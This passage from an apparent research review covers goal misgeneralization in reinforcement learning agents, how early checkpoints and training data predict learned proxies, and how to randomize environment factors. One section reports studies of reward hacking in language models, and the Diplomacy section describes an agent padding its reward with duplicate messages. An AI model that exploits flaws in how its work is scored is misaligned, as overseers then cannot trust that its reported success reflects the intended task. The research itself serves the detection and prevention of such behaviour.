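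The experiment varied the amount of data, not the length of training on a fixed dataset, but for an agent that keeps receiving new levels, longer training also means more data. The most worrying case is an early checkpoint that pursues the intended goal when the final agent will not, because the designer then has no reason to look again.

### One feature can hide the next

A dominant shortcut can also keep a network from learning other features at all. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In one experiment, the researchers brightened all the training pictures of dogs and darkened those of cats, then tested the network on unaltered pictures. Learning to use brightness had kept the network from learning the other features.

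The reason lies in how a network learns from its errors. With the usual loss for classification, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the network already gets that example right. The influence is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a shortcut has produced a margin of 5, the same example teaches the network about other features roughly 75 times more slowly.

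*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for very wide networks, in which strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to another. It also demonstrates the effect with points in two curved, interlocking groups. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the groups, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Neither longer training nor several common ways of improving generalization helped.

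Gradient starvation makes early checkpoints more reliable in one respect, because the first shortcut an agent learns tends to stay. But a pilot may then show only one proxy at a time. If the designer randomizes the factor behind that proxy, the full run may learn a second proxy that the first had suppressed. The designer therefore needs a new pilot after every change to the levels.

Yang and colleagues' experiments with car pictures show how much timing can matter when there are two shortcuts. They tested an earlier method, Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly, finds the examples it gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second run. When the first run lasted one epoch, the final network lost 8 percentage points of accuracy on cars with an unusual background and 13 on cars with an unusual object nearby. When it lasted two epochs, the losses were 23 and 5, so the extra epoch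 changed which shortcut the method mostly fixed. SPARE lost 5 and 3 points on the same two groups.

### Agents change their own training data

Unlike the network in these image experiments, a reinforcement learning agent influences its own training data, because its actions determine what it sees next. Early in training, a CoinRun agent often dies before reaching the end of a level, so it sees few frames with a coin or an end wall. The agent's own habits also create correlations, but only later in training, so no early checkpoint could contain a proxy based on them.

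The best evidence on how an agent's goal develops comes from a small maze. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find cheese in an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In their main setting, the cheese was deliberately placed in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random square in the rest. Training typically went through three stages:

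1. The agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top left corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a suitable route.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The agent stayed in each stage for a long time and then changed quickly. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping one run after 2,000 updates would have left an agent with the wrong goal. A designer who inspected that checkpoint would have described the agent accurately but mispredicted what it would be like at the end of training.

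They explain the stages with singular learning theory, which studies how learning trades accuracy against complexity. Complexity here depends on the geometry around a solution: a solution is simpler if more of the nearby weight settings do almost as well. Let $G$ be a policy's regret (how far its average reward falls short of the best possible), $C$ its complexity and $n$ the number of episodes. An idealized learner prefers policies with a low value of

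$$F = nG + C \log n$$

A simple policy with higher regret can win at first, but the first term eventually dominates. The learner switches from policy 1 to a more complex policy 2 with lower regret when

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{C_2 - C_1}{G_1 - G_2}$$

Across 25 agents, the estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, a difference of about 200 between the last two. If going to the corner lowered average reward by 0.05, the switch would come at roughly 43,000 episodes according to the formula. If it lowered average reward by 0.005, the switch would come at about 530,000. These episode counts are only illustrations, because the theory describes an idealized learner and nobody has yet worked out its exact relation to gradient descent.

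If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent loses no reward by going there, and the formula gives no point at which it would switch to seeking cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had found that agents trained this way keep going to the corner, which agrees with the XOR result. An early proxy is most likely to last when the training levels contain no exceptions to it, which is also when the designer most needs to find it.

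Two further results from the maze complicate inspection. When the discount rate penalised delay less, some agents skipped the corner-seeking stage, so changing one training setting can remove a proxy from the early checkpoints. Late in the third stage, estimated complexity fell although the agent's behaviour hardly changed, apparently because the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same policy. Feature labels from an earlier checkpoint could therefore be out of date even if the goal is the same.

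*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same theory to the influence of individual training examples. It predicts that an example's influence rises and falls during training and peaks when the network moves between stages. If so, the levels that seem responsible for a proxy at one checkpoint may not be the ones responsible for it later.

There is little evidence from CoinRun itself. Pandev made attribution maps at five points during training, but even the last came after only about 0.05% as much training as Hilton and colleagues gave their agent.

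### Early signs of reward hacking in language models

Researchers have tracked behaviour through training more closely in language models, where the concern is usually reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Reward hacking raises the same practical question of whether an early measurement predicts later behaviour, although, as with Pan and colleagues' traffic agents, it is not goal misgeneralization.

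Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks and noted when at least half of a model's answers first exploited a loophole. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Among runs that started from the same model, the timing changed with the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task, and it also varied between repeated runs. A single early hacking rate was therefore a poor predictor of when a model would reach that point.

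Tracking how behaviour changed worked much better. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each task, it tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or something else, and how each batch of answers changes those probabilities. Its predictions of when the hack would take over in a model with 4 billion parameters missed the median time by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five actual runs of the larger model missed by 23.5%. But the simulator needs a detector for the hack, so it can forecast when a known problem will take over but can't find an unknown proxy.

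Researchers at EleutherAI tried to detect exploits while they were still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. They trained a copy of the model on examples of exploits, had the copy write out reasoning, and gave the start of that reasoning to the original model. This made exploits more common, so they adjusted their estimate mathematically to account for the added text. Early in training, the method underestimated the true exploit rate by orders of magnitude. A low early estimate is therefore not good evidence that the behaviour will stay rare.

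### Features tracked through two Diplomacy runs

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to tracking internal features during training. They trained a language model with 235 billion parameters to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. Two runs of 25 batches each produced 6,400 game records in total. One run improved steadily and the other stalled.

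Yan and colleagues gave the agent's text to a separate model, Gemma, and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from Gemma's activations. The features therefore describe what the agent wrote, not what happened inside its own network. This is practical when the agent's activations are unavailable, but it can't reveal a goal that leaves no trace in the text.

The two runs earned about the same reward until batch 9, but a simple classifier using 20 autoencoder features could tell them apart fairly well from batch 6. Most of this signal came from one feature, which tracked whether the agent correctly used the command for ending a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to use this command.

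Three batches of warning could save money on a long run, but this was a failure of competence, with no sign of a wrong goal. The classifier also had examples from both runs, whereas a designer with one pilot run would see a feature stay flat and need to know that it should rise.

The successful run also produced something closer to a proxy. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases, and Yan and colleagues used a feature to discover that it had started sending duplicates. They then noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked the duplicate entries, and a keyword search confirmed both behaviors. The unrewarded duplicates suggest that the agent had learned something broader than "send more messages".

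Some features changed too late for a short pilot run to catch. The agent's references to empires and royal titles, part of its habit of posing as Napoleon, rose sharply at batch 13, about halfway through training. People also found many of the features hard to use. In a study with 32 participants, one description of the agent's changing behaviour raised their accuracy at telling early text from late text by 52 percentage points, while another lowered it by 28.

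### What a decisive test would record

None of these studies identifies a proxy from an agent's internals early in training and then checks the same agent at the end. To test this, researchers would train many agents to completion in a game with a known proxy and save checkpoints at 1%, 10% and 100% of training. At each checkpoint, one team would name the proxy from the agent's internals and ordinary play. A second team, without knowing the first team's answers, would test which goal the agent pursues on altered levels.

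The researchers would need to compare the early readings with always guessing the most common proxy. If 90 of 100 agents end up seeking the wall, guessing "the wall" every time is right 90% of the time without inspecting any agent. Games in which agents with different random seeds learn different proxies would therefore be more informative than CoinRun. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's coloured shapes are a good candidate. At 40 minutes per agent, 100 full runs would take about 67 hours on one graphics processor.

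Testing more agents gives a tighter limit on how often the proxy changes after an early checkpoint. If none of 20 agents changed its proxy between 10% and 100% of training, the true share that change could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 agents changed, the limit would be about 3%.

Some agents should train on levels with no exceptions to the proxy and others on levels with a few, since theory suggests that early proxies last longer when there are no exceptions. The test should also include agents whose whole training run is short. Many training methods lower the learning rate toward the planned end of the run, so an agent that completes a short run may differ from a checkpoint taken at the same step of a long one.

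## Predicting learned preferences from training data and earlier runs

Using an early checkpoint requires training an agent for a while and then interpreting it. Some researchers skip the interpretation and use the training data to forecast what a run will learn, sometimes along with earlier runs whose outcomes they know. Of these studies, Brown and Young's work on maze agents is the closest to the problem of proxy goals, because the reward in their mazes often did not determine which feature of an object an agent should pursue.

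### Scoring what 298 agents prefer

Brown and Young trained agents in random 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent and the object started on random squares, so position couldn't serve as a proxy. But an agent rewarded for reaching red crosses could learn to go to red things, to crosses or to both, and collect the same reward in each case.

Each agent trained for one or two stages of 3 million time steps each, with a different goal in the second stage. In some stages the maze also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained without distractors and 190 with them. All had the same network design, with 4.8 million parameters.

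The tests used 24 objects, one for each combination of four colours and six shapes, which gave 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes for each pair. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They then checked whether each agent's choices fitted together. Suppose every object has a score $V$, and the agent chooses between two objects with probability

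$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

An agent with consistent preferences that usually takes A over B and B over C should take A over C even more often, whereas an erratic agent would break this rule. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of an agent's pairings and tested them on the rest, excluding pairs in which the agent took the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent took more often in 89.73% of these pairings. So most agents had a fairly consistent ranking of the objects, although training did not require one.

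### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these scores before an agent is trained. It replaces the agent's millions of parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

Write $\phi$ for a list that describes an object, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest, and $w$ for the ten numbers. The object's score is

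$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $S$ is the saliency matrix, which stays fixed during the simulated training. It determines how fast training on a feature raises that feature's score, and how much of the effect spills over to other features. If the maze contains only the goal object, the agent reaches it with probability

$$\Pi = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching nothing. With two objects, the denominator is the sum of both exponentials and 1.

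The simulation adjusts $w$ to raise $\Pi$, together with a bonus for randomness whose weight is $\tau$. For a goal $g$ without a distractor, each step moves $w$ by an amount proportional to

$$(1 - \tau v_g)\,\Pi(1 - \Pi)\; S^\top \phi_g$$

Everything before $S^\top \phi_g$ is a single number, so $w$ moves along a straight line and stops when $v_g = 1/\tau$. The settings of $w$ that give the goal this score form a flat surface, or a line if $w$ has only two numbers. Training projects $w$ onto that surface, meaning it moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. A second stage starts from there and projects $w$ onto the surface for the second goal.

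Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$, 57 numbers in total, to agents whose preferences they had measured. All the agents share the same values.

### An example with two features

Suppose red and cross are the only features that matter, $S$ multiplies red by 2 and cross by 3 with no spillover, $1/\tau = 1.3$, and $w$ starts at $(0, 0)$. Training on red crosses moves $w$ in the direction $(2, 3)$. The goal's score is $2w_1 + 3w_2$, which reaches 1.3 at $w = (0.2, 0.3)$, where red contributes 0.4 and cross 0.9. If this agent were offered a blue cross and a red ring, it would reach the cross first 50% of the time, the ring first 30%, and neither 20%.

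Now add a stage of training on red rings, where only the colour counts. The result depends on which stage comes first.

| Training | Score of red | Score of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Red rings, then red crosses | 1.3 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 1.3 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the agent already gives anything red a score of 1.3 when it starts training on the red crosses. It learns nothing from them, so its score for the cross shape stays at zero. In the third row, the agent learns its score for the cross shape in the first stage, and training on red rings doesn't change it.

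The real agents showed milder versions of both effects. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds. Another, trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The second result resembles both gradient starvation and blocking in animal learning. The dominant feature here was left over from an earlier stage of training. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal presented with the first.

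A designer who finds a proxy late and responds with more training should worry about both effects. In the example, no amount of further training on red crosses would teach an agent that values red to value crosses. The designer would have to add red objects that earn nothing. With a distractor present, the simulated training also pushes down the score of the distractor's features. By the formula for that case, the score for cross rises 2.25 times as fast as the score for red at the first step of training from scratch, and 4.5 times as fast if the maze contains a red ring that earns nothing.

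### How well the forecasts did

Brown and Young fitted the method to all 298 agents. For 87.71% of pairings, it correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. Accuracy was 79.03% when they rescaled the results to exclude mazes where the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents used for fitting, but the error was barely larger on held-out training sequences.

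Two harder tests checked whether the method could predict results for kinds of training that were absent from the data used to fit it. The table shows the average divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities of the three outcomes, where zero is a perfect prediction.

| Forecast | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 |
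| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method predicted the preferences of two-stage agents using only evidence from one-stage agents, with about half the error of a baseline that assigned equal probabilities. A forecast based only on the last stage did much worse, which confirms that early goals persist. The order of the stages mattered less than the small example suggests. Brown and Young found strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature.

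The last column is the most relevant to changing a training environment. An obvious way to remove a proxy is to add a worthless object that shares one feature with the goal, and the method predicted the results of such changes without being fitted to any of them.

All of these results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. The method assumes that features contribute to an object's score separately, so it can't describe an agent that pursues red crosses but is indifferent to other red things and other crosses. Each agent had a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that preferences can differ between seeds, and no forecast based on the training alone could predict those differences. Without repeated seeds, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

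The method's most serious limit for finding proxies is that somebody has to name the features in advance. It can forecast how much an agent will value red because colour was on the list, but the list would not have included "move right" in CoinRun.

### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour, which agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks that classify images. But the yellow-line agent of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour. It chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where the line blocked the way to the gem. Predicting the second result from the first study's preference for shape would have given the wrong answer.

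The reverse rule also fails. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention the argument that agents should be expected to follow colour because they receive it directly in the pixels, whereas they have to learn shape. If that were enough, Brown and Young's agents would have followed colour too, but they did not.

Those agents didn't follow a single rule either. The agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. The fitted matrix gives cross a strength of 8.9, ring and plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, 1.6. If $w$ starts at zero, these figures imply that shape supplies about 67% of a red cross's score but only 44% of a red diamond's. The preference for shape over colour is therefore an average across the shapes and colours in this game.

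Several differences between the two mazes could explain the conflict. Langosco and colleagues' agent saw a maze up to 25 squares across in an image 64 pixels wide, so each square was only two or three pixels wide. Brown and Young's agents had 16 pixels per square, which made shapes much easier to make out. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also preferred the gem, in small mazes where the shapes were visible. The colours also differed: yellow shares a colour channel with red, whereas the red, green and blue objects in Brown and Young's maze each used a separate channel. The networks had different designs too, and no one has tested these differences one at a time.

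A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a bias found in one setup will hold in another. The measurement method may transfer better. The designer could train a batch of agents that take little compute to train in the actual game, using the full run's image format and network design, and estimate the strengths again. That still assumes that small and large networks weight the features alike, which Brown and Young did not test.

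### Adding a dataset's average to a language model

Latent policy gradients must be fitted to earlier agents. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning a language model without any training runs, a task they call Data2Behavior.

Their method feeds each training text to the model before fine-tuning and records the activations at the last token. In each layer, it averages these over the $n$ texts:

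$$h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The researchers then ask the model a test question and add a multiple of this average to its activations $a$:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h$$

If the model's answers change, the prediction is that fine-tuning on the texts would change them in the same way. The cheese vector in the maze agent worked similarly, but it was the difference between activations in two situations, which isolated the cheese. Nothing is subtracted to get $h$, so it contains whatever the texts have in common.

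The main test used four datasets built to give a model a hidden preference, such as one for pandas. People and language models had screened out any texts that appeared related to the preference, so neither a keyword search nor a judgement by GPT-4o predicted it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, named each target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

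| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, at 22% compared with an actual rate of 98.4%. The forecast for New York had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary texts also made the model almost stop naming New York, with a rate of 0.8%, so the drop seems to come from fine-tuning itself. The special dataset raised the preference slightly relative to ordinary texts. The method may detect how a dataset differs from others but miss the effects common to all fine-tuning.

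Even the good forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A designer who hasn't yet run the training can't know which value is best, and the predicted rate depends heavily on $\alpha$. With an average over 256 of the Reagan texts, it was 16.6% at $\alpha = 1$, 17.6% at 2 and 10.0% at 3, where the model's output started to become nonsensical.

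Tests of unsafe behaviour had similar problems. Four datasets without openly harmful requests each made Qwen3-14B somewhat less safe. The method predicted a rise in unsafe answers for all four but ranked them badly. It predicted the highest rate, 52.1%, for a set of ordinary instructions, where the actual rate was 44.9%. It predicted only 45.1% for a set of secure computer code, which had the highest actual rate, 47.9%.

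The method also depends on a pretrained model that already has associations with pandas and presidents. A CoinRun agent starts from random weights, so averaging its activations before training would reveal little about what it will value.

### Predicting how one value affects others

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how to predict a different kind of spillover. AI companies train language models to follow principles such as giving honest feedback on creative work, and training on one such value can change how a model treats other values.

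They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 49 of them, one value at a time. For each value they used two methods, imitation of example responses and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions.

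If a model sided with a value in a fraction $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training and $a'$ after it, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap, so $G = 0.5$. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives $-0.5$. Each model and training method yields a 49-by-66 table of these effects.

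To forecast the effects, Liu and colleagues measured how similar two values look before training. They compared the values' written descriptions. They also had the model process responses that follow a value and responses that violate it, took the difference in average activations, and compared these differences between values. The rank correlation with the true effects was 0.05 for written descriptions and 0.45 for the best activation-based methods. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on one value can affect a second differently than training on the second affects the first. This asymmetry alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.89.

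Reading the activations predicts rank far better than reading the descriptions, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. A designer might use the activations to choose which side effects to test for first, but not to rule any out.

The similarities between values were much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Between the smaller and larger model of the same family, trained in the same way, the correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Researchers could therefore measure the similarities in a small pilot model and use them for a large one, though forecasts based on them would still be only moderately accurate.

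Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, report a higher correlation, 0.741, between predicted and actual changes in a model's values during DPO. They also found that most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, so the forecast had probably picked up one general tendency instead of many separate values. (Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* makes similar forecasts in order to clean up preference data.)

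*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a fuller account of the project, describes a dataset that made the model less safe, even though the preferred response in each pair was the safer one. The forecast had been that the model would become safer. It was wrong because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what the model would have written by itself. What a model learns from a dataset depends on what it already does, just as an agent that already pursues everything red learns nothing about crosses from a training stage with red crosses.

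Earlier training can also change how widely a new behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models under various standing instructions, such as to be playful, and checked whether the new behaviour also appeared under other instructions. It spread less when the instructions put the model in a state far from its default, a distance they could measure before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another. In one experiment, they first trained a model to respond under the playful instructions as it would by default, then trained it under the same instructions to praise users' solutions. The model confirmed wrong solutions 5.6 percentage points more often under the playful instructions than under others, compared with 26 points without the first step.

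### What an inspected pilot could add

The simplest use of a pilot run is to measure a preference directly. Wang and colleagues' forecasts for pandas and New York each took about 450 seconds of computing, while the fine-tuning they were meant to replace took 2,519 and 1,708 seconds. In the same time, a designer could have run roughly a fifth of the panda fine-tuning or a quarter of the New York fine-tuning. Asking the partly trained New York model for its favourite city might well have exposed the New York error, although Wang and colleagues don't report how early the answers changed.

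Inspecting a pilot agent's network could also reveal features that nobody thought to list. A designer who found something like channel 121 in the maze agent, which pointed up towards the usual corner, could add "near the top right corner" to the features in the simulation. The simulation would then forecast how strongly the fully trained agent would value the corner under different sets of training levels. The two methods could complement each other well, because inspection has trouble showing how much a feature matters to an agent's choices, and the simulation only covers features that someone has listed.

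A more ambitious approach would read the saliency matrix from a pilot instead of fitting it to many agents. Brown and Young interpret $SS^\top$ as measuring how similar two objects are to the network, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that activations contain some of this information. The Heist agent is a reason for caution. It responded almost identically to the keys and the gem, so a similarity measure based on those responses would not have shown the order in which it pursued them.

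Brown and Young's mazes would be a good place to test these ideas. Researchers could inspect agents after the first training stage, use what they find to predict preferences after the second, and see whether the error falls below 0.185. They should also compare the result with a forecast that starts from the first-stage agents' measured choices and ignores their internals. Running a first-stage agent through a few hundred mazes takes little compute, and its scores already predict most of its other choices. Inspection would have to beat this forecast, and it is most likely to do so when the proxy is something no one thought to put in the test mazes.

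## Turning an internal feature into an environment factor to randomize

Finding a proxy that nobody had thought of helps a designer only if it leads to something the designer can change. Nobody can randomize channel 121 of the maze agent, but the level generator can move the cheese. Researchers have used most of the methods needed to get from one to the other, though usually separately. Put together, they give a procedure with five steps:

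1. Label the feature by looking at the frames where it is most active.
2. Vary the simulator's settings independently and measure which ones change the feature's activation.
3. Ablate the feature to confirm that the agent's behaviour depends on it.
4. Vary the responsible setting in the training levels.
5. Train a new pilot agent on the changed levels and inspect it again.

### Finding the setting behind a feature

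Suppose a designer has found a feature in a CoinRun agent and labelled it "end of the level". The label fits both the coin and the wall behind it, so it doesn't yet say what to vary. To find out, the designer generates frames in which the coin, the wall and other settings change independently of one another, and records the activation $a$ for each frame. The share of the activation's variance that a setting $z$ explains is

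$$S_z = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid z]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

The numerator measures how much the average activation moves when the setting changes, and the denominator measures how much the activation varies overall.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. The coin and the wall each appear in half of the frames, and the table shows the feature's average activation.

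| | No wall | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | 1 | 7 |
| Coin | 3 | 9 |

The feature averages 8 with the wall and 2 without it. Both are 3 away from the overall average of 5, so the wall contributes a variance of 9. The averages with and without the coin are 6 and 4, so the coin contributes a variance of 1. If enemies, platforms and everything else add another 2, the total variance is 12, of which the wall explains 75% and the coin 8%. The designer would conclude that the feature mainly tracks the wall, even if every one of its top examples from ordinary play contains a coin.

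Ordinary levels would not have separated the effects of the coin and the wall, because the two appear together or not at all. The activation would average either 9 or 1. The variance between those averages is 16, out of a total of 18, so the coin and the wall would each seem to explain 89% of the variance. Shares that add up to more than 100% are a warning that the settings did not vary independently.

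Shares that add up to much less than 100% can mean the feature responds to a combination of settings. If the activation is 8 when the coin and the wall are both in view and 0 otherwise, each explains a third of the variance, and the remaining third comes from their combination. A low total can also mean the designer left the responsible setting off the list.

The shares also depend on how often each setting changes. If the wall appeared in only 5% of the frames in the first example, it would contribute a variance of $36 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 1.71$, and its share would fall to 36%, even though the network is the same. The raw differences in activation are therefore worth checking too.

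A designer who can make levels that separate the coin from the wall could run the agent on them and watch what it does. Measuring activations doesn't require complete, playable levels with a correct reward, and a few thousand random frames can cover a dozen settings at once. But for the maze agent, a regression on behaviour alone had already suggested that the distance between the cheese and the corner mattered. Where levels are easy to generate, the designer should both watch the agent and measure its activations.

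The list of settings should begin with those that never changed in training. Shah and colleagues suggest studying how often such fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when they are varied at test time. There are always many fixed features, so knowing the usual rate would help a designer decide how long to keep looking.

### Checking that the behaviour depends on it

Changing a setting can change a feature that the agent never uses. One way to check whether the agent uses the feature is to change the setting twice, once normally and once while holding the feature at its original value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hiding the wall lowers the probability of moving right from 0.90 to 0.60, but only to 0.80 when the feature is held fixed. The feature then carries about two thirds of the wall's effect, and the rest reaches the actor by other routes. Real features may carry less.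 In Hilton and colleagues' agent, removing the buzzsaw feature had only about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible.

It also helps to know whether the network still contains the feature that the agent should have used. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why an agent can fail in a changed environment. The early layers may not extract the necessary information (recognition), or the later layers may misuse it (decision). To tell these apart, they keep the early layers as they are and retrain only the later ones in the new environment. With all rewards measured in the new environment, let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the original agent's average reward, $V_{\text{part}}$ the reward after this partial retraining, and $V_{\text{new}}$ the reward of an agent trained there from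 the start. The total loss is

$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{part}})}_{\text{recognition}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{part}} - V_{\text{old}})}_{\text{decision}}$$

They tried this in a tiny maze where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. In training, the colour of the key and door always showed which of three places the door was in. In the test, both were always grey. They trained an ordinary agent, one that could not see colours, and one that could not see the door. All three did well in training. The table shows their test losses, where 1 is the worst possible.

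| Agent | Total loss | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Colours hidden | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Door hidden | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The ordinary agent and the one that couldn't see the door failed about equally badly, but for different reasons. On average, the ordinary agent's early layers had kept most of the information it needed, although this varied a great deal between training runs. The other agent had learned to rely on colour because it had no better cue. Ablating a colour feature could therefore help only the ordinary agent, if either. Hiding the colours during training worked completely, and this is the most useful result for a designer because hiding them changes what the next agent learns.

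### How much variation is enough

Once the designer knows which factor to randomize, a small amount of variation may be enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that more randomization helped further. Of the 100,000 levels they normally used, 2% is 2,000.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position by a smaller distance but in more of the levels. They repeated the CoinRun experiment with 10 random seeds and spread the coin evenly over the last part of each level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. Spreading it over the last 20% was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level, although the coin apparently had just three horizontal positions in that range. An agent trained with the coin fixed at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible,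 so it mostly collected coins by accident.

The maze agents needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and enlarged the region from 1 to 16 squares across. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was "quite large". Mini and colleagues studied an agent trained with a region 5 squares across, and it still missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose.

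In a region of that size, the cheese is rarely on the corner square, so nearly every training maze counts against the goal "go to the corner square", but almost none count against "go to the corner region, then look for cheese". This may also explain why so little variation was enough in CoinRun. An agent on its way to the last fifth of a level passes through the rest, so once it has learned to look for coins, it will come across them wherever they are. A mouse heading for the corner, however, never sees most of the maze up close. If this explanation is right, the number of altered levels matters less than whether a slightly broader proxy would still earn full reward in them.

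Abdel Sadek and colleagues give another reason not to rely on the 2% figure. They built three gridworlds and varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal. With plain randomization, agents in one game kept going to the usual corner instead of the cheese until the share reached about 10%. Agents in a version of Keys and Chests also needed about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese normally lay on a dish, about 1% was enough, and training for much longer slightly lowered the share needed. Moving a coin takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to start at 10% or more.

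The designer can also let an adversary choose how much to randomize, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend. Their methods store the levels where the agent falls furthest short and train it on those more often. In the corner game, every such method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the two goals. One method also randomly edits stored levels, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization even when no original level separated the goals, provided its edits could produce one that did. A designer who has traced a proxy to a setting could allow edits to that setting and let the adversary decide how often to make them.

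However, an adversary needs a good estimate of the best possible reward. In Keys and Chests, the level-editing method did worse than plain randomization when it used the best score so far on each level as its estimate. The levels that distinguished the goals had few chests, so agents rarely scored high on them by chance, and the adversary underrated those levels.

### Policies that a person can read

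Marton and colleagues came closest to completing the whole procedure when they found a wall-following rule by reading a decision tree and removed it with randomized training. The rule was easy to match to a setting because the tree and the level generator both use object positions. The agent receives a 3 by 3 grid of nearby squares, and each node in the tree tests whether a certain object is on a certain square. The generator's settings are the positions of the goal and the lava. The tree's two main rules did not involve the goal, so the goal's position was an obvious setting to vary, and no one had to measure activations to see this.

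The experiment randomized the goal and the lava together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. This is a minor problem in a gridworld, but where each additional factor makes training harder, the designer would want to know which to randomize.

Such trees also train quickly enough to serve as pilot agents. On simple control tasks, training took less than 30 seconds per million time steps on average, and the finished trees had about 50 nodes. Most earlier methods train a neural network first and then fit a tree to imitate it, so a person may read rules that the network doesn't follow. In one gridworld, the network scored 0.963 and a five-level tree that imitated it scored 0.583. Marton and colleagues avoid this by training the tree directly and using a neural network only for the critic.

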